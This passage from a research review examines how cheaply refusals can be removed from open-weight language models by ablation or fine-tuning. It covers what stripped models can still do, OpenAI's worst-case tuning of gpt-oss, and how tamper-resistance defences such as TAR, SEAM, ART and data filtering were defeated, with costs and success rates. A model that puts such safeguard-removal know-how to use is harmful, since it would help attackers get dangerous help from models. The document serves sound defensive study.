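The same chips could do the removal in roughly one hour if it took the 30 GPU-hours extrapolated from K3's total parameters. Scaling by active parameters, which better matches the arithmetic the model performs, gives just over one GPU-hour. Neither figure allows for the difficulty of training across 32 chips. Feng and Bertoncini report in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (2026) that they had to redesign parts of their company's training system to fine-tune the model efficiently, but they were adjusting all of its weights, and LoRA would demand much less. Fifty hours of failed attempts on the rented chips would cost $3,200, about as much as running the finished model for two days.

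## What a model can do once its refusals are gone

The low cost of removing refusals matters only if the model still gives useful answers afterward. This is difficult to test directly because a proper test would need realistic dangerous requests with expert-written answers, and publishing such a set could help the people it is meant to guard against. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as harmless questions on related subjects.

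### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model stripped, and they estimate those capabilities by multiplying two scores:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

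The researchers measure accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless, but they cover knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers count whichever of the four options the model rates as most probable as its answer, so a model can still be marked correct on a question it would have refused to answer. They measure the compliance rate on a separate set of 1,111 harmful requests, using a grader built by Souly and colleagues to decide whether the model complied.

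In an example with invented numbers, a small model answers 50% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 4% of harmful requests. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.02. Removing its refusals leaves its knowledge unchanged but raises compliance to 90%, so the score becomes 0.45 and the safety gap is 0.43. A larger model has the same compliance rates but answers 80% of the knowledge questions correctly. Its score before removal is about 0.03, almost the same as the small model's, but it rises to 0.72, a gap of 0.69.

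Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Meta's Llama 3 family. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion, and removing refusals barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests, while models stripped of their refusals complied with up to 95%. The gap between the original and stripped models therefore widened with size, mainly because larger models answer more accurately. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family showed the same trend.

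Llama 3.3 70B was an exception because it complied with many more requests before anyone altered it. Its score as released was therefore closer to its score with refusals removed. A small safety gap can thus indicate either weak refusals or limited knowledge.

The measure is crude. Guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so a model that knew nothing but answered 90% of requests would score about 0.23. Multiplying the scores also assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous requests as harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is too high if this assumption is wrong. Picking the right option is also much easier than writing a correct plan. The gap is more useful for comparing models than for judging whether a particular model could help someone cause harm.

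### Ordinary ability after removal

Another approach is to make a model refuse something harmless. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, taught or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics and biology, then got past the refusals in several ways. Because these questions have known answers, the researchers could check whether the models still got them right. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

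$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Some jailbreaks that rewrote the question reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. A drop that large would take a model from solving 90 problems out of 100 to solving about 7. These comparisons use the model's score before it learned to refuse and its score on only the questions it answered once its refusals were bypassed or removed. Fine-tuning the refusals away largely preserved accuracy, but it used correct answers on the forbidden subject, which someone removing real safety training might not have.

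Tests of models whose real refusals had been removed mostly found small losses too. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Directional ablation lowered one model's score by 2.1 points and changed the other models' scores by less than a point. Young ran five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding on the 42 stripped models from the main searches. Their average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points.

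A badly chosen edit can do far more damage. Young also tried a corrected version of one method, meant to take full effect on models whose design weakens the ordinary edit. It lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores by 21 points on average and by 53 points on one of the coding tests. The search had accepted the edited model as close to the original because it compared only the first token of each answer. Anyone removing a model's refusals therefore has to test its abilities as well as count its refusals, but standard tests are free and would have exposed this failure.

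The losses can also be uneven. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used ablation to reduce refusals in a model meant for soldiers. At a refusal rate of 49%, its score on a combat medicine test hardly changed, while its score on another military test fell by 16.2%. Heavier ablation lowered its score on a test of truthfulness by up to 21.8% but had no significant effect on school mathematics. The model's reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often.

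Fine-tuning may harm written answers more than ablation does. Dombrowski and colleagues had another language model rate answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. The fine-tuned Llama models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models, while the ablated ones scored about the same as the originals. The multiple-choice tests did not show this decline. Some of the 2023 findings that fine-tuning did little damage were based on such tests, so they may understate the damage.

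### Compliance without competence

A model can keep its abilities and still be of little use for its user's task. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and 10 harmful requests outside that permitted work. The table shows scores averaged across the three models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

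| Change to the model | Score on security tasks | Refusals of security tasks | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Trained on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction made the models comply with nearly five times as many harmful requests, but their score on the security tasks rose by only 0.04. Isaac and Gervais conclude that a model's willingness to comply with a request does not by itself make it able to carry the request out.

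The models refused only 17% of the security tasks at first and still refused 11% afterwards, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. Even if they had gone from zero to full marks on every task they stopped refusing, their average score could have risen by only about 0.06. Limited skill lowered their scores much more than refusals did, as one would expect of such small models.

The small gain may also be noise. In an earlier trial with fewer prompts, the same kind of edit lowered all three models' scores. The largest model's score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 in that trial but rose from 0.39 to 0.54 in the main test. There were also only 30 harmful requests, so the rise in compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 is a rise from 3 answers to 14.

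Training on 240 examples of security work raised the task score much more than ablation did. The improvement was smaller on a stricter check, a set of four repair tasks that the researchers graded by running the code. The pass rate was 0.25 for both the original and the ablated models, and 0.50 for the trained ones. Four tasks are too few for a firm estimate, but both results fit the explanation that removing refusals lets a model use the skill it already has, so a model with little skill gains little.

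### Side effects on judgement

Ablation can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with refusing. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave models the role of research director at an investment fund and asked them to predict whether shares would rise or fall. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange over 18 weeks and produced 21,600 decisions. It compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with stripped copies of each, made by one well-known publisher. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

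Given the same evidence, the stripped Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the stripped Qwen model 7.4 points more often. The stripped models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, so the market's overall rise during the period cannot explain the difference. Both stripped models also used fewer words of doubt than the originals when asked to criticise their own decisions.

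After ablation, the models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. If ablation simply made models less inhibited, both should have become more confident. The drop in Gemma is tiny, so the stronger evidence against this explanation is how differently the same kind of edit affected the two models.

These changes do not amount to a loss of ability. The stripped models followed the required format every time, and no version, original or stripped, showed any skill at picking shares. Gemma's answers became somewhat less specific about what would change its conclusions. Fafuła tested one publisher's edits on one task in Polish, so the same optimism might not appear with other edits, tasks or languages. Still, when a stripped model is used to make decisions, its judgements are likely to differ from the original's in ways that refusal tests would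 not detect.

The stripped Gemma model also came with an outdated file for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions. A user might have blamed the resulting odd behaviour on the edit to the weights, but Fafuła noticed the problem, discarded those results and ran the test again with the correct file.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists undoing a model's safety training and fine-tuning the model to perform better at harmful tasks as separate things a malicious user could do.

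*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) used 20 harmless chemistry tasks to measure the effects of ablation and further training. Removing Llama 3.3 70B's refusals by ablation lowered its score only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.81. A version with further training scored 1.41. That gain is about ten times the loss from ablation, so the training must have done more than restore the lost performance.

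A model can sometimes learn a new skill from little data, as in Isaac and Gervais's experiment, which used 240 examples. Rare and dangerous skills are harder to teach, partly because only an expert can tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious published attempt to add dangerous skill to an open-weight model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported this kind of test before release.

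Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good reinforcement learning tools, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could give gpt-oss substantial further training.

The researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then trained it to perform as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields.

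In biology, the training improved many scores. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the trained model beat the human expert baseline. Testing only the released model can therefore understate what it can do after this training. The trained model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a further set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, but often by a small margin. It had a clear lead on only one of the four tests, and on another it roughly matched the Chinese model Kimi K2.

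In cybersecurity, the training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. The other methods they tried added no more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which extra training on hacking did little to fix.

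OpenAI was testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the model. Wallace and colleagues note that a real attacker might do better, because the study used limited specialist training data and simple tools, and because more pretraining on hazardous text might have added knowledge that their method could not. OpenAI had filtered some biology data out of the original pretraining, though its comparison with a less filtered model found that this had little effect. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same further training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

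At $2 per GPU-hour, the attacker's $1 million budget would buy 500,000 GPU-hours, nearly a quarter of the 2.1 million that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. The budget is also 400,000 times what Volkov spent removing the refusals from Llama 3 70B. It is an assumption about what an attacker could afford rather than a measured price for any particular skill. Wallace and colleagues also note that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would probably have.

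### Open models since gpt-oss

Those results describe the open-weight models of mid-2025, and the leading ones have improved a great deal since then, even without modification by attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable at cyberattack tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026 and is much newer than o3. The finding that gpt-oss mostly stayed below o3 is therefore weak evidence of what someone could do with the best open-weight models now.

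In July 2026 the British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot AI published its weights. On a benchmark of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

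The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, but those networks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

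K3's one success came under favourable conditions. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it access to the network. They call the results preliminary, and they estimate K3's overall cyber ability from the Chrome benchmark alone.

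K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in these tests, so the institutes did not have to remove them. They did have to switch off the safeguards around the closed American models. K3's safety gap was therefore close to zero for these tasks, and an attacker would have gained very little by spending even a few dollars to remove its refusals. The assessment did not cover biology, where refusals had made a large difference to some of gpt-oss's scores.

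In October 2026 Moonshot AI introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). If the company weakened the ability itself, and not just the model's willingness to use it, the protection depends on how much it costs to train the skill back in.

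## Attempts to make removal expensive, and tests of them

Most of the models in these experiments had ordinary safety training, with nothing added to stop people from undoing it. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences meant to raise the cost of removal. Some train a model to keep refusing after its weights change, some make the model useless or misleading if it is altered, and some keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. All of them aim to increase tamper resistance, the effort needed to undo a safeguard by changing the weights. Researchers often report this effort in training steps. One step is one update to the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples, and 10,000 steps can take only a day or two on one rented chip.

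### Rehearsing the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, rehearses attacks during training. The software simulates fine-tuning the model on harmful material for a few steps and measures how harmful the result is. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats this many times. Roughly, training minimises

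$$\text{average harm}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big) + \lambda \times \text{damage}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, and $\text{damage}(\theta)$ for the loss of ordinary ability. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily that loss counts.

The main version of TAR is designed to remove knowledge related to weapons. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A second version is designed to protect refusals, but they reported only a marginal benefit.

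*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated three of those attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model protected by TAR. Before the attacks, the protected model scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions, the score expected from guessing. TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the developers' own software, changing only the random choices. The best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR was applied. The published results were within the range of the new ones, so the developers had reported their runs accurately but had done too few.

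Other small changes also reversed the result. Using different training software or slightly different settings made the attacks more reliable. With an early version of TAR, Qi and colleagues raised the model's score above 45% without changing its weights, just by presenting the questions in its usual conversation format. Much of the supposedly removed knowledge was therefore still there. TAR's developers fixed this weakness in a later version, but that version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

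The corrected version also did much worse on unrelated tasks. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on MMLU fell from 65.7% to 55.0%. It also complied with 32.2% of harmful requests outside biology, compared with 22.2% for the original model. Few developers would release a model with such losses, even if the protection worked.

Qi and colleagues found the same fragility in RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. In Qi and colleagues' repeated runs at two of the original settings, the worst results were almost as harmful as those from an unprotected model.

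### Models that break when retrained

A self-destructing model is meant to lose its general ability if an attacker fine-tunes it for harm. SEAM, a 2025 method by Yuhui Wang and colleagues, does this by controlling the direction in which fine-tuning would move the model's weights. For any set of examples, one direction improves the model's answers most quickly. SEAM trains the model so that the direction for harmful examples points away from the direction for ordinary ones.

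Suppose a toy model has two weights, and harmful training moves them along (1, 0) while ordinary training would move them along (−0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, $1 \times (-0.8) + 0 \times 0.6 = -0.8$, where −1 means exactly opposite. Each harmful update therefore undoes some of the model's ordinary ability.

TAR and SEAM both assume that the attacker will train the model further. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two attacks that require no training, directional ablation and supplying the first few words of a compliant answer. Ablation was much more effective. It raised attack success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% for a 1-billion-parameter model with TAR and 96% for an 8-billion-parameter model with SEAM. The SEAM model kept its abilities because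 it had not been retrained.

These rates are for an attacker who makes many edited copies of a model, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 copies of the 8-billion-parameter model complied. When they chose a single copy in advance using separate requests, SEAM's rates on the three test sets were 58%, 84% and 8%. With ten copies chosen the same way, the rates were 70%, 96% and 93%. Ten copies take up about 160 gigabytes, which is easy to store.

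The results for TAR are less certain because Kuo and colleagues give its success rate on HarmBench as 33% in one table and 77% in another, for what seems to be the same attack. TAR resisted better than SEAM on most of their tests, but it again reduced ordinary ability, lowering the MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM.

### More attacks, and longer ones

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because developers had each tested their defences differently. They applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, so an attack could not succeed by merely breaking the model. At least one attack worked on each model, producing a harmfulness score above 0.74 on the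 0-to-1 scale of Souly and colleagues.

Five of the 21 models had extra defences, including TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model got 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of these defences reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, yet the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious attacks.

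The defences did better against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. A tuned version of a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such methods might therefore help a company fine-tune a model for ordinary work without accidentally weakening its refusals.

According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas independent testers put the best result at several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* that their attacks of about 10,000 steps on a 6.9-billion-parameter model took 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours if that was the time for one run. The rough costs below are based on those timings and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

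| Training steps | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (an example of "several hundred") | 1 | $2 |
| 5,000 (claimed for TAR) | 17 | $34 |
| 10,000 (the *Deep Ignorance* attacks) | 34 | $68 |

The cost of a step varies with the model and the amount of text in each batch. Some of the TAR tests used batches with two to four times as many examples, which could raise the middle figure to about $140. So even if the developers' claims are true, the attack they describe resisting would cost a few hundred dollars at most.

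Someone who has the weights can also keep training past the point where a defence's test stopped. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) review 15 defences and argue that all of them share this weakness. Each protects against a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for a few steps, and nothing enforces the protection after release. The developer could simulate longer attacks, but the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the finished model.

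The team tested six of the defences on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each protected model at three different training speeds, with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples in each run. All 72 resulting models were more harmful than at release, with an average rise of 0.372 on Souly and colleagues' scale. The average is more informative than the count, since even a tiny increase counted. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest speed, all six protected models finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

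One defence kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness low throughout the training. In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability, the intended effect of a self-destructing defence. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences can delay an attack but rarely prevent it. The delay took little compute to overcome. If the examples averaged 300 tokens, a full run processed 8.1 million tokens, which would take an A100 about 40 minutes at half its maximum speed.

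### Defences against ablation

Ablation works because removing a single direction can stop most refusals, so one defense is to make refusals harder to isolate. Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* describes several attempts. Extended-refusal training spreads the refusal over many tokens, so that it depends less on the signal at any one point. DeepRefusal repeatedly removes refusal directions during training and trains the model to refuse without them. Another method adds a decoy signal to mislead software that searches for the refusal direction. When the attacker accounted for the decoy and searched again, the attack's success rate recovered to 65%.

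Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which, like TAR, simulates an attack during training, but uses ablation instead of fine-tuning. Each training step finds the ablation that does most to make the model give harmful answers, then adjusts the original weights to make those answers less likely. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

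Kuo and colleagues tested both fine-tuning and ablation on Llama 3.1 8B. Since an attacker needs only one method that works, the last column below gives the higher of the two success rates.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Ablation | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% | 76.8% |
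| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

Combining TAR with ART gave the best protection, but an attacker could still get two-thirds of the harmful requests answered. ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning. An attacker might do even better, since Qi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack's settings could break TAR.

### False answers

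*Fool's Gold* instead assumes that the attacker will remove the refusals. Russinovich trains the model to give fluent but wrong answers once they are gone. Each false answer in the training data has one critical detail changed, such as a quantity, while the rest stays the same. An attacker who has to check every detail gains much less from the model.

The software trains this behaviour by simulating ablation and teaching the model to give the false answers only in its ablated state. Separate penalties keep the released version refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones as before. Russinovich first tested the mechanism with a harmless marker phrase and showed that a model can learn a behaviour that appears almost only after ablation. A model trained under simulated ablation produced the phrase in 0.55% of answers before a real ablation and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training,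 the figures were 78.31% and 0.14%.

Russinovich then tested false answers to chemical and biological requests as a protection on eight models of 9 to 122 billion parameters. Seven met the success criteria he had set in advance. After ablation, 51% to 90% of their answers had a flaw that would make the procedure fail, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for unprotected models that were also ablated. Another language model made most of these judgements, and a human expert checked some of them.

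Asking the same question many times weakens the defence, because correct details may recur while false ones vary. Combining 64 answers produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests with Qwen3-14B and 62.5% with Qwen3.5-27B. The result for the larger model is serious because an attacker can generate 64 answers cheaply.

Further training can also repair the model if the attacker has another source of information. Training the ablated Qwen3-14B on answers from a different stripped model reduced its share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The share for an unprotected model after ablation was 20%. Training on deliberately falsified answers did not repair the model, so the accuracy of the new material mattered as well as its subject. Training that rewarded the model only for complying left more than half of its answers flawed.

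This defence also does nothing against jailbreaks, and it fails if the developer has already published an unprotected version of the same model. It could cause accidents too. In an audit of answers after ablation, 6.9% of the protected model's answers might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers that unprotected models gave. Someone who downloads an altered copy for an innocent purpose may not know that its instructions are unreliable.

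### Leaving the knowledge out

Pretraining data filtering acts much earlier, so that an attacker has to teach the model knowledge it never acquired.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, to test how well filtering the training data works. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. Their filter first searched every document for terms typical of the subject and passed those with fewer than two, about 92% of the pretraining text. In the strictest version, they discarded everything else. In another, for the final stage of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as acceptable. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

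The researchers redesigned the test because a model could score 46% on the original questions by choosing the longest answer. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a version that never showed the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

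O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of material the filter had removed. The attack made two passes over 24,453 documents, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The researchers reported that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as unfiltered models with safeguards added after pretraining. The best of those added safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

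The 305 million tokens equal about one part in 1,800 of the model's training text. Removing the refusals from Llama 3 took roughly one part in ten million. Relative to their training, the filtered models withstood an attack about 5,500 times as large, though the two experiments measured different things.

The computing still cost only about $70. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number, because anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that good material for an attack might need expert help and cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the computing bill. But they had no measurements of how good the material has to be, and people who obtain a suitable collection can share it.

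Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this in an unaltered model, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. A person who can find the right document could read it without a model, so a filtered model may add little when the danger is in one accessible source. This limitation is more serious if the model can search, combine many papers and explain them to someone who could not follow them alone.

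Filtering pretraining data also works better for keeping out facts than attitudes. Two other groups filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. Insulting someone requires no rare knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. Filtering therefore cannot replace training a model to refuse requests for hate speech or harassment.

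### Why OpenAI saw little effect

According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading developers already do some basic filtering. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss are less encouraging than those in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI removed hazardous material from the model's pretraining data with filters it had used for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models had similar scores in general science and mathematics, so if the cut had any effect, gpt-oss should have been weaker in biology. After the researchers trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

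The two findings may differ because the teams removed different amounts of text. If 1,000 documents explain a technique and a developer deletes half of them at random, the model can still learn it from the other 500. O'Brien and colleagues tried to delete nearly all such documents. OpenAI's comparison may also provide little evidence about its hazard filters, because if o4-mini's data had gone through the same filters, the halving would have been the only difference between the models' biology data.

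The tests also measured different abilities. WMDP tests knowledge of specific facts, while OpenAI's tests include finding faults in laboratory procedures, which a model may be able to do with general biology and good reasoning. OpenAI's model was also about 17 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*, which were weak for their size. A stronger model may be able to infer more of the missing information.

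Wallace and colleagues did not test how hard it would be to restore the filtered material. They suggest that an attacker may gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology text, since OpenAI's filtering had so little effect, but they concede that adding the filtered documents back could improve the model further. Their results are therefore compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, which is evidence that knowledge is hard to restore once filtering has kept a model from learning it. The gpt-oss comparison is evidence that a developer's filtering can fail to prevent that learning in the first place.

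Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by also training against the unwanted subject. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data of models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters. Once every 50 steps of ordinary training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical research papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

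| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The benefit of suppression grew with model size. General text prediction suffered little, although the models also became somewhat worse at biology. But filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens of further training, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million. Much of this gap probably comes from how each study measured what the models had learned. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, and may still be unable to answer a question about a particular virus. Glarou and Jaggi also left general biology,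 which overlaps heavily with medicine, in the training data.

In absolute terms, 2.09 million tokens is very little for a 1-billion-parameter model. An A100 at half its maximum speed would process them in about a minute and a half. The twentyfold gain would matter far more if it carried over to a large model and to knowledge as specific as that in *Deep Ignorance*, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

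### What size of attack a defence should withstand

Qi and colleagues compare these defences to safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether that is enough protection for the contents. A developer could similarly describe a model's tamper resistance by stating which methods the attacker may use, how much computing power and data they have, and how much ordinary ability the model must retain for an attack to count as successful.

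A hobbyist with $100 can buy 50 GPU-hours at $2 each, enough for the whole fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* and some failed runs. A defence that only requires more training steps will therefore not stop hobbyists unless it requires far more than anyone has demonstrated. Zloczower and colleagues cite a similar argument from computer security, that few realistic attackers can make 100 attempts but not 1,000. Missing knowledge is a better obstacle to hobbyists, who are unlikely to have a large collection of accurate specialist documents or the expertise to check them.

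OpenAI assumes an attacker with at least $1 million for computing, enough to repeat the *Deep Ignorance* attack almost 15,000 times. Such a group can also pay for expert data, which O'Brien and colleagues estimate would cost tens of thousands of dollars, or a few per cent of its budget. Finding experts willing to help with a weapon may be much harder than paying them.

A state can also train its own model, so nobody has to spend more on defeating a defence built into the weights than it would cost to build an equivalent model. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 2.1 million GPU-hours of training for gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million, plus the cost of the research behind it. Even a perfect defence would only briefly delay a government that already has this research, the chips and its own specialists.

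## Modified models in public circulation

Experiments show that people can remove a model's refusals cheaply, but they don't show how many people do this or how they use the resulting models. Hugging Face provides some evidence about the supply of these models, because each one published there has a dated public page. There is much less evidence about the people who download them.

### Counting stripped models

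For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models with their safety training removed that were published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything uploaded by 15 prolific publishers. It found 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages where people post models or data, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them into five categories.

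| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| Blends of stripped models with others | 547 |
| Datasets for removing refusals or similar purposes | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

A repackaged copy is a stripped model converted to another file format, usually one that stores each weight less precisely so the model fits on a home computer.

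GPT-5 labelled each repository once, and 10a Labs did not compare the labels with human judgements, so the error rate is unknown. The count also leaves out other hosting sites, such as China's ModelScope, and models that people keep private. It may include the same weights more than once if they appear on several pages.

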